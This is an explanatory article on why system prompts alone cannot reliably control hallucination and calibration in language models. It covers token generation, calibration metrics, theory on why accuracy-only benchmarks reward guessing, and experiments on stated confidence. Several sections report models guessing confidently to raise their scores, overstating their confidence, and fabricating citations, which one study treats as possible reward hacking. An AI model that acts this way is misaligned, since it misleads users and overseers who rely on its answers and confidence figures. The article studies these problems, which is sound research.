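# Why calibration and hallucination in language models are hard to control through system prompts alone

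## What calibration, hallucination and abstention mean, and what a system prompt does

A system prompt contains standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages to a large language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers use it to set a product's name, tone, tools and rules. Many also use it to try to reduce hallucination and improve calibration. A model hallucinates when it presents a plausible but false or unsupported statement as fact. It is poorly calibrated when the confidence of its answers doesn't match the share of them that are right.

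A short prompt of this kind might read "Be confident and direct. Never make things up." Real prompts contain similar instructions. OpenAI's prompt for GPT-5.1 in Codex CLI, a coding assistant that runs in a terminal, specifies a direct tone and "confident, senior-engineer energy" in progress updates. In a copy on the site Tech Dev Notes, the prompt later includes the line "Do NOT guess or make up an answer." *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (Singh and Okcular, 2025), OpenAI's advice to developers, includes a sample prompt that casts the model as the world's greatest research assistant, tells it to start answering immediately, and forbids it to invent facts. The guide also suggests a rule against fabricating figures or references "when you are uncertain".

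System prompts commonly include instructions about hallucination and accuracy. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) collected 407 system prompts from 62 vendors and counted 4,725 rules with emphatic wording such as NEVER or MUST NOT. Of these, 229 concerned hallucination or accuracy, about four times as many as concerned harmful content. Most of the prompts were leaks or outsiders' reconstructions, so the counts are rough.

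The short prompt's instruction to "be confident" concerns wording, so a model can follow it in the same way on every question. To follow "never make things up", the model has to treat questions differently depending on what it knows about each. How far can a system prompt make it do that?

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, small chunks that are often a word or part of a word. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that an English token averages about three quarters of a word. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A 200-word answer takes roughly 270 of these steps.

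No step in generating text checks whether it is true. Suppose a user asks for the birthday of an obscure nineteenth-century engineer. After the words "She was born on", nearly all the probability goes to tokens that begin a date, because dates follow those words in ordinary writing. If the training texts included her birthday many times, the right date will probably dominate. If they included it once or never, the probability may spread over many dates, but the software still picks one and produces an equally fluent sentence.

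The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. Pre-training adjusts them on a huge body of text, so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually came next. This yields a base model, which continues text and has no settled habit of answering questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in the stages that Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, describe:

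- Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on examples of good replies, from which the model picks up the habit of following instructions.
- Preference training uses people's judgements of which replies are better, and makes replies of the preferred kind more likely.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding, and strengthens whatever led to right answers.

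*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic form of the last stage of training, in which a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. "I don't know" also earns 0 because it is not a correct answer, so guessing instead can raise the reward but can't lower it.

### What a system prompt changes

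All of those stages change the weights, but a system prompt does not. Software joins the system prompt and all the messages so far into a single text, with markers that show who wrote each part, and the model continues that text. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* gives an example in which the system prompt describes a friendly chatbot that always responds in the style of a pirate. When the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the model replies in pirate dialect that humans cannot eat helicopters. The model used the dialect because of the prompt, but its information about helicopters came from training.

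The instruction also does not stay in the model afterwards. Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens* explains that the model does not retain the conversation and receives the whole text again each time, although the chat window makes the exchange look continuous. Developers' software therefore sends the system prompt with every request. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes this for Ark, a research prototype whose system prompt grew from 13 lines to 33, largely by trial and error.

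The only facts a system prompt adds are the ones written in it. If a shop pastes its returns policy into the prompt, the model can answer from that policy, but the instruction "never invent facts" gives it no information about anything a customer might ask.

Text at the start of the input can still change much of the computation that follows. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, compared the internal activity of open models with and without various system prompts. In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona noticeably changed the activity in an average of 50% of the network's layers (the successive stages of its computation), compared with 45% for prompts about format and 5% for near-empty prompts. None of the five categories of prompt they tested was about accuracy, so the study does not show whether an instruction to be truthful has as broad an effect.

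### Hallucination, abstention and coverage

A hallucination, as defined above, is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The second half of the definition matters when judging prompts. A wrong date that comes with a clear warning that it is a guess is an error, but the model has not presented it as fact. A prompt can thus lower the count of hallucinations by making false statements rarer or by attaching more warnings to them, and the user of a medical or legal product may care a lot which of these happened. (Some computer scientists dislike the word itself, because it treats software as if it had perceptions. It has stuck anyway.)

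Abstention means declining to give a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues count "I don't know" as abstention, along with replies that express uncertainty, explain why the question is unanswerable, or answer only part of it. In their example, a dog owner says the prescription is 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The question leaves out the dog's weight, so a reliable model should say that it cannot give a figure yet. Refusing for safety or company policy reasons is different, because the model may well be able to answer.

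*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the input, as with the dog's missing weight, and no further training would remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, such as the engineer's birthday, and more training data or a document search could reduce it. The usual measures of calibration treat both alike. An instruction to admit uncertainty also has to cover both, though noticing that a question lacks a number is a different task for the model from noticing that its training lacked a fact.

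Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers instead of abstaining. A model that abstains on every question never hallucinates but is useless, so a fall in hallucinations means little unless we also know the coverage. One way to balance the two is to set a confidence threshold, *t*, and have the model answer only when its probability of being right is above *t*. This requires a numerical estimate of that probability.

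### Where a confidence figure comes from

Token probability is the signal closest to the model's workings. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low probabilities, so researchers often correct for length. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that even on multiple-choice questions, the probability depends on decisions such as which tokens to count as the answer. Free text poses a deeper problem, because the probability applies to only one wording of a fact that may be worded in many ways. A variant called P(True) avoids this by showing the model a question with a proposed answer, asking whether the answer is correct, and reading off the probability of "true".

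Measuring confidence by agreement across repeated samples requires no access to the model's probabilities. A researcher asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and checks how often the same answer comes back. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) draws eight responses to each mathematics problem, groups mathematically equivalent final answers, and uses the largest group's share as the confidence, so six matching answers out of eight give 0.75. With eight samples, the confidence can only change in steps of one eighth, and sampling takes eight times as much compute as a single response. A model that makes the same mistake every time will also score 1.0.

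Verbal confidence is what the model states in its output, as a number or in words. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, collected it by showing each model its own earlier answer and asking it to choose one of ten grades, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This is the cheapest signal, and apart from the general tone of an answer it is the only one that ordinary users see. It is also the one that a system prompt can change most directly, because a statement of confidence is generated text like any other. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that it mixes two questions: whether the model carries a sign of its own uncertainty, and whether its words express that sign accurately. A model may have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements, or the reverse. (Researchers with access to a network's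 internal activity can look for the sign there too, with a small statistical model called a probe.)

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives 70% confidence, 70% are right, and likewise at every other level. The standard measure of departures from this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into *M* bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

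$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the total number of answers and |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number in bin *m*. A value of zero is perfect. The value shifts somewhat with the choice of bins.

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, works answer by answer. It is the average squared distance between the confidence *c<sub>i</sub>* and the outcome *z<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

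$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and on average a forecaster gets the lowest score by giving the true probabilities.

Discrimination is the ability of a confidence signal to separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a name left over from radar. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of bets won, with a tie counting as half a win, as in the definition that *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) uses:

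$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

The symbols *c*<sup>+</sup> and *c*<sup>−</sup> are the confidences of the right and the wrong answer. A value of 1 means the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance.

### Ten questions, six right answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions, attaches "90% sure" to every answer, and gets six right. All ten fall into one bin, with a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.6, so the calibration error is 0.30. All 24 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one are tied on confidence, so AUROC is 0.5.

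The developer now adds a line to the system prompt, and the model attaches "60% sure" to every answer instead. Confidence now matches accuracy, so the calibration error drops to 0 and the Brier score improves from 0.33 to 0.24. But AUROC stays at 0.5 because every answer has the same confidence, so a user learns how accurate the model is overall but not which four answers are wrong.

Another model might assign 90% confidence to the six right answers and 70% to the four wrong ones. It is still overconfident on its mistakes, and its calibration error is larger than the original model's. But withholding answers below 75% confidence would remove every mistake and keep every right answer.

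| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Answers kept at *t* = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 | ten, of which six right |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | none |
| 90% on the six right, 70% on the four wrong | 0.34 | 0.20 | 1.0 | six, all right |

The pattern in this artificial example also occurs in practice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports real datasets on which a model's confidence was about right on average but nearly the same for correct and incorrect answers. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), verbal confidence, an internal signal and a behavioural signal based on consensus had statistically indistinguishable calibration errors of 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043. But the consensus signal had more than twice the resolution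 of verbal confidence. Resolution is the part of the Brier score that rewards giving different confidence to answers with different chances of being right. The comparison is loose because the calibration errors were measured on a different set of questions for each signal.

Even training can improve a model's average calibration without making it better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Wang and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that penalised miscalibrated statements of confidence. Its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not rise, because the model had only shifted its stated confidence among a few values it used often.

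An instruction about confidence can therefore try to do two things. One is to shift the model's general level of confidence. Engineers have long done this with arithmetic. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, rescaled their models' token probabilities with a single number, which improves calibration without changing the ranking of answers, and so leaves AUROC unchanged. "Be less sure of yourself" is a rough verbal equivalent. The model doesn't have to assess any particular question, and the developer only has to know roughly how often the model is right. But the instruction works only while the questions stay about as hard. If the next ten are easier and the model gets nine right, a uniform "60% sure" is off by 0.30 again, this time because it is too low.

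The other task is to sort the known from the unknown. This requires information about the specific question, which must come from the model's weights or its input. A system prompt can instruct the model to use any such information it has, which may well help if the model wasn't already using it. "Never make things up" depends on this sorting, as does "when you are uncertain" in OpenAI's suggested rule, whereas "Be confident and direct" concerns the general level of confidence.

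## What statistical theory says about guessing and admitting ignorance

A model trained only on true statements can still produce false ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explained why in the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which they revised for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. In their account, pre-training pushes models towards false statements about facts they could not have learned, and models keep guessing after post-training, when they could say "I don't know", because the usual tests reward guessing. A system prompt can't supply the missing facts, but it can state that different rewards now apply.

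### Calibrated models and arbitrary facts

The argument about pre-training grew out of a theorem on arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A model best predicts sentences about such facts by spreading its probability over many plausible people, dishes and days, but most of the sentences it then generates are false.

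Calibration here concerns how often a model generates a statement, whereas in the first section it concerned the confidence a model attaches to an answer. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability are, on average, that common in ordinary text. Kalai and Vempala proved that the hallucination rate of such a model is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear once, about half of the model's own statements about lunches will be false.

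The proof assumes training text without errors, at most one fact per document, no prompt, and no way to tell which unseen statements are true. Post-training can reduce hallucination while making the model less calibrated, so Kalai and Vempala did not conclude that hallucination is inevitable. But Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. Under much the same assumptions, a model that generates anything outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate some of the time, and more data alone does not fix this. The assumptions exclude arithmetic, where a rule determines the answer in cases the model has never seen.

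### From generating text to judging it

Kalai and colleagues generalised the theorem with a four-step argument that compares generating text with judging whether a given text is valid.

1. Divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors. For hallucination, an error is a text with at least one plausible falsehood in it, and "I don't know" counts as valid. Assume that the source of the training text contains no errors.
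2. Set up a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are random errors.
3. Use the language model as the judge. It labels a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Otherwise it labels the text an error.
4. Compare the judge's mistakes with the errors that the same model generates.

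The result is a lower bound on the share of errors in what the model generates:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of test items that the judge misclassifies, and |*V*| is the number of valid texts. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model assigns to texts above the threshold and the total the training source assigns to the same texts.

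The factor of 2 comes from how the test mixes its items. If the judge accepts an error as valid, the model must generate that error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is twice that error's share of the test. If the judge rejects valid texts, the model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so the rejected valid texts together receive at most |*V*|/|*E*|. But a calibrated model gives the texts at or below that threshold as much total probability as the training source does, so the rest of that total must go to errors.

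Pre-training tends to make *δ* small. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, training could still easily improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities down or up. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this pattern, since the model was well calibrated after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning.

One person's birthday gives a simple example of the bound. One date is true and 364 are false, and a model with no information gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. The true date makes up half of the test, so the judge's error rate is 0.5. With *δ* at zero, the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 0.997, which is almost exactly the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

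Now suppose that the model always writes "I don't know", although the training source always gives the date. It makes no errors, which is consistent with the formula. The model gives all its probability to a text that never occurs in the source, so *δ* is 1 and the bound is negative. A model can therefore avoid errors by abstaining, but only by departing from the text that pre-training teaches it to imitate.

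### Facts that appear only once

Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model can learn to judge them well. Birthdays follow none. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues derived a more specific bound, which extends the earlier theorem to models that receive prompts and may abstain:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. |*E<sub>c</sub>*| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, such as 364 for a birthday. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. With a billion training examples, the two middle terms are each about half a percentage point. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a calibrated base model will give a false birthday at least about 19% of the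 time. Kalai and colleagues cite an empirical study by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the relation.

The errors come from facts the model never saw, and it may still get the once-seen facts right. The number of once-seen facts is used to estimate how many facts the model never saw, which statisticians call the Good-Turing estimate. If a collector has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%, because a sample with many species caught only once has probably missed many others.

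The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) treats the answer to an unseen question as if it were picked at random after training, since training did not depend on that answer. The judge can then do no better on the question than a coin toss.

The supplement also describes a learning method that nearly attains the bound. It memorises every answer in the training data, including those that appear once. It answers "I don't know" to each question exactly as often as the training source does, and otherwise picks an answer at random if the question is unseen. The resulting model is perfectly calibrated, but its abstentions depend on how often other people declined to answer rather than on what it has learned. This illustrates why Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding abstentions to the pre-training text would resolve most hallucinations.

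Facts that appear only once in training data are just one source of error. Books and articles usually appear many times, so the theorem doesn't explain why models invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores information less reliably than a database. In the preprint, they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The probable cause is that the model receives the word as tokens rather than letters, since a related model that spelled the word out step by step correctly counted one D.

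### Is hallucination inevitable?

The bounds above apply to calibrated models, but Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) made a broader claim about all language models in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They treat a model as a program that turns each input into an output, and count any difference from the correct output as a hallucination. Their proof uses diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. They list all the models in the rows of a table and all possible inputs in its columns. They then define the correct output for the first input to differ from the first model's output, the correct output for the second input to differ from the second model's, and so on down the diagonal. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one input, and a slightly stronger construction makes each of them wrong on infinitely many.

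Xu and colleagues infer that changing the prompt cannot eliminate hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) likewise describes such results as holding regardless of architecture, training or prompt engineering.

These theorems have little bearing on how often a product makes mistakes. The proof lists the models first and then defines the truth so that they fail, but real questions are not chosen that way. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, point out that infinitely many errors can still be rare. A model that failed only on questions longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many inputs, but few users would ever notice. Suzuki and colleagues prove that the probability of error can come arbitrarily close to zero, given enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, but their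 theorem does not establish how much data a real product would need.

A model that can abstain can in principle avoid hallucinating, though it could leave a very large share of questions unanswered. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe a system with a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It answers "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3+8", says "I don't know" to anything outside its range, and never hallucinates. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that a model that answers any question beyond its training data will be wrong in *some* possible world, but this doesn't make a calculator wrong about arithmetic in ours.

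### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk with the same title as the preprint, Vempala (2025) saw no reason in principle that post-training couldn't eliminate hallucination. Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are scored for its failure to do so.

Most tests use the same scoring as the basic form of reinforcement learning in the first section: 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If *q* is the probability that the model's best answer is right, guessing earns *q* points on average, so it beats abstaining whenever *q* is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so over thousands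 of questions a model that guesses will outscore one that admits ignorance.

Developers use tests called benchmarks to compare models and choose training methods. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth, WildBench, gave a little. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it made more than three times as many errors.

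### The threshold rule

A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *L* points, and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering is worth more than abstaining when

$$q - (1-q)L > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

To place this threshold at a chosen value *t*, set *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t* and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

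Alternatively, the scorer can reward abstention. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and "I don't know" earns *t*. Answering then earns *q* on average and abstaining earns *t*, so the model should again answer only when *q* is above *t*. The two schemes are equivalent, because subtracting *t* from each score in the reward version and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the penalty version's scores.

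Take a threshold of 0.75 and a model with a 60% chance of being right. The penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so answering is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, against 0 for abstaining. In the reward version, answering is worth 0.6 and abstaining 0.75. The model should abstain in both cases. At lower thresholds the same model should answer:

| Threshold *t* | Penalty *L* | Expected score for answering at *q* = 0.6, with penalty | Reward for abstaining (answering earns 0.6) | Best choice |
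|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.75 | abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0.9 | abstain |

(The preprint lists the penalty for 0.75 as 2, a slip that the Nature version corrects.)

Error penalties are an old idea, and some school examinations use them. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks should also state the penalty in the question, so that the model can take it into account. They suggest putting the rule in the prompt or system message, with wording that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident".

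Ordinary instructions are much vaguer than a stated scoring rule, which at least specifies how much risk the developer will accept. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any confidence threshold for answering between 0 and 1 fits that ranking. "Never make things up", read literally, sets the threshold at 1, which would rule out nearly every answer.

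### What the prompt leaves to the model

Stating the payoffs fixes *t* and *L*, but the model still has to estimate *q* for each question. The three models in the first section's example each got six of ten questions right, with different stated confidence. Suppose all three receive a prompt with a threshold of 0.75 and a penalty of 3, and each follows it exactly, using its stated confidence as *q*:

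- The model that is 90% sure of everything answers all ten questions and scores 6 − 4 × 3 = −6. It would have done better to abstain throughout.
- The model that is 60% sure of everything abstains throughout and scores 0.
- The model that is 90% sure of its right answers and 70% sure of its wrong ones answers only the six it gets right, and scores 6.

All three obeyed the prompt perfectly. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, guessing is the best strategy whatever the value of *q*, so a model can learn to guess without any sense of its own reliability. It needs that sense to follow a threshold rule well.

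Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) object in *Incentives or Ontology?* that the preprint's incentive account assumes a model has access to its own uncertainty. They argue that token probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, not whether the model knows something, and that "I don't know" is just another pattern it can learn to produce. Their criticism of the assumption is fair. The proof that guessing is optimal starts from a test-taker that already has beliefs about which answers are right, and does not show that a language model has such beliefs or can act on them.

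Ackermann and Emanuilov go further and claim that the transformer, the standard design for language models, can't represent its own uncertainty at all. That doesn't follow, because models tend to be right about facts that appear often, so a signal of how common a pattern is may still help separate right answers from wrong ones. In their experiments, a separate program called a "Licensing Oracle" checked claims against a structured store of facts and forced the model to abstain when a claim failed. They report that this prevented all false answers. The result is good evidence for external checks where such a store exists, but it doesn't show that the model had no useful signal of its own.

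OpenAI argues that it can be easier for a model to recognize its limits than to answer correctly. A small model that has learned no Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, but a model that has learned some must estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. That is harder, and most questions that matter to a developer probably require it.

It is also unclear how much of the problem incentives cause. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating them empirically. Naboulsi tried to separate them by putting 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve open models at different stages of training. Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations in the prompt also raised the rate sharply in post-trained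 models but not in base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. However, Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where fabrication was most tempting, and it did not. Models might also fabricate sources simply because the prompt tells them to supply some. Naboulsi's verdict on whether rewards were to blame was "possibly, but not proven", since settling the question would require changing the rewards during training.

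The theorems also don't predict the hallucination rate of any particular product. To apply the once-seen-facts bound, a developer would have to count such facts in the training data and measure the model's calibration after post-training. If post-training has made *δ* large, the bound may fall to zero and rule nothing out. And even if guessing is the best strategy under one scoring rule, a model won't necessarily change its behaviour when a prompt specifies another. Kalai and colleagues say a model has behavioural calibration if it abstains whenever its chance of being right is below the stated threshold. The preprint leaves open whether existing models have this ability, and for the Nature version they tested the rule on four leading models.

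## Experiments that ask models to state their confidence

A threshold rule works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right on each question, and the simplest way to get an estimate is to ask for one. In the standard experiment, a model answers a set of questions and states its confidence in each answer as a percentage or a word from a fixed scale. Researchers then compare the stated confidence with the share of answers that are right. The request can go in a system prompt, such as one in *BAS* (2026) that instructs the model to answer as briefly as possible and finish with a confidence between 0 and 1.

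Small differences in experimental design can change the results a lot. Some researchers ask for the answer and the confidence together, while others ask for the confidence in a second message. Ding, Ni and Bi (2025), in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, compared the two methods on models that answer questions about images. On one set of questions, confident wrong answers made up 14% of Qwen2.5-VL's responses when it gave both together, and 67% when it was asked for its confidence afterward. On another set, the choice of method made almost no difference.

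### Early results

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested assistant models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 on trivia, science questions and common misconceptions. The models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. This was useful to developers because many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities.

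Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that the confidence figures models stated were too high. The figures clustered between 80% and 100%, mostly in multiples of five, perhaps because the models were imitating the way people talk about confidence.

Stated confidence has not outperformed token probabilities in every study. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, asked GPT-4.1 short factual questions from SimpleQA and had it give several guesses with a percentage for each. The percentages had an AUROC of 0.632, compared with 0.800 for the probability of the answer's tokens, and their calibration error was also higher. Ding and colleagues also found token probabilities more reliable than stated confidence, but they used held-out questions to choose the cut-off only for the token probabilities.

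### Overconfidence in open models

Small open models can state confidence figures that are almost useless. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with about four billion weights, 1,000 trivia questions. The model answered 57% correctly but stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7%. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance. Cacioli reports that other models with three to nine billion weights also give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when the request is minimal. Gemma's output probabilities contained information that its stated confidence lacked. A measure of how widely it spread its probability over the first token of its output had an AUROC of 0.701 on the same questions.

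Models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on multiple-choice questions. They placed each of the four options in either the model's part of the conversation or the user's, then asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. When the answer appeared to come from the model, confidence given as a percentage was 18 points higher on average, and confidence given on a scale of words was 27 points higher. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 11 and 22 points.

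Only one of the four options could be right, so the confidences for each question should have added up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the average total ranged from 198% to 315% when the answers were in the model's part of the conversation, and from 135% to 243% when they were in the user's part. The researchers put every option in the model's part in turn, so the model had not chosen most of the answers there. But the bias also appeared in arithmetic and in open-ended questions.

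Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore suggest showing a model its own answer as if the user had written it. This requires one more call and improves the level of confidence, but they did not measure AUROC, and confidence fell for right and wrong answers alike. The developer's software also has to move the answer into a user message, which a line in the system prompt can't do.

### Results on leading commercial models

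The best commercial models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. These were split equally between spatial puzzles, calculations, questions about the exact words of well-known texts, and questions that were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

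Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%.

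The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as good confidence estimates, so the ranking doesn't measure calibration alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had given 82.7% as its confidence every time, its score would have been 0.827 × 0.173, or about 0.143. Its actual score was lower (better), so its stated confidence must have been higher, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones. The mix of questions made this easier than usual, because a model can distinguish a sum from an unknowable fact without much ability to assess its own memory.

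More reasoning generally helped. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that the stated probabilities may partly reflect how a model follows instructions rather than how uncertain it is.

A newer model was badly overconfident about much harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (August 2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved shapes with calculus. They asked it to choose ones it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and to state its chance for each. They then excluded those that were already solved or badly formulated. On the remaining 87, the model's average stated chance was 61.7%, but it solved only nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse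 than the 0.25 it would have earned by saying "50%" every time.

The model's ranking of the problems was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 3 of the 61 problems it rated below 70%, 3 of the 17 in the seventies and 3 of the 8 in the eighties. It rated one problem at 90% and failed to solve it. A mathematician could sensibly start with the highest-rated problems and ignore the percentages.

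Nine successes are too few to measure the ranking precisely. The selection rule also exaggerates the overconfidence, because the list contained only problems that the model rated at 50% or more. The model gave these figures before attempting the work, which may be harder than judging a finished answer.

### Telling a model to be more or less confident

Direct instructions can change a model's stated confidence substantially. In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote five versions of a request for confidence. The "cautious" version warned the model that it was making important decisions and should avoid giving wrong answers with high confidence. The "very cautious" version also told it to give low confidence on almost all answers. Across seven sets of questions, the cautious version lowered GPT-3.5's average confidence by less than 2 percentage points, while the very cautious version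 lowered it by 15 to 26 points.

The extra sentence in the very cautious version concerns only the general level of confidence. The cautious version, which requires the model to notice which of its answers may be wrong, had almost no effect on average confidence. The "confident" version, which told the model to avoid giving a *right* answer with low confidence, slightly lowered the average on all seven sets.

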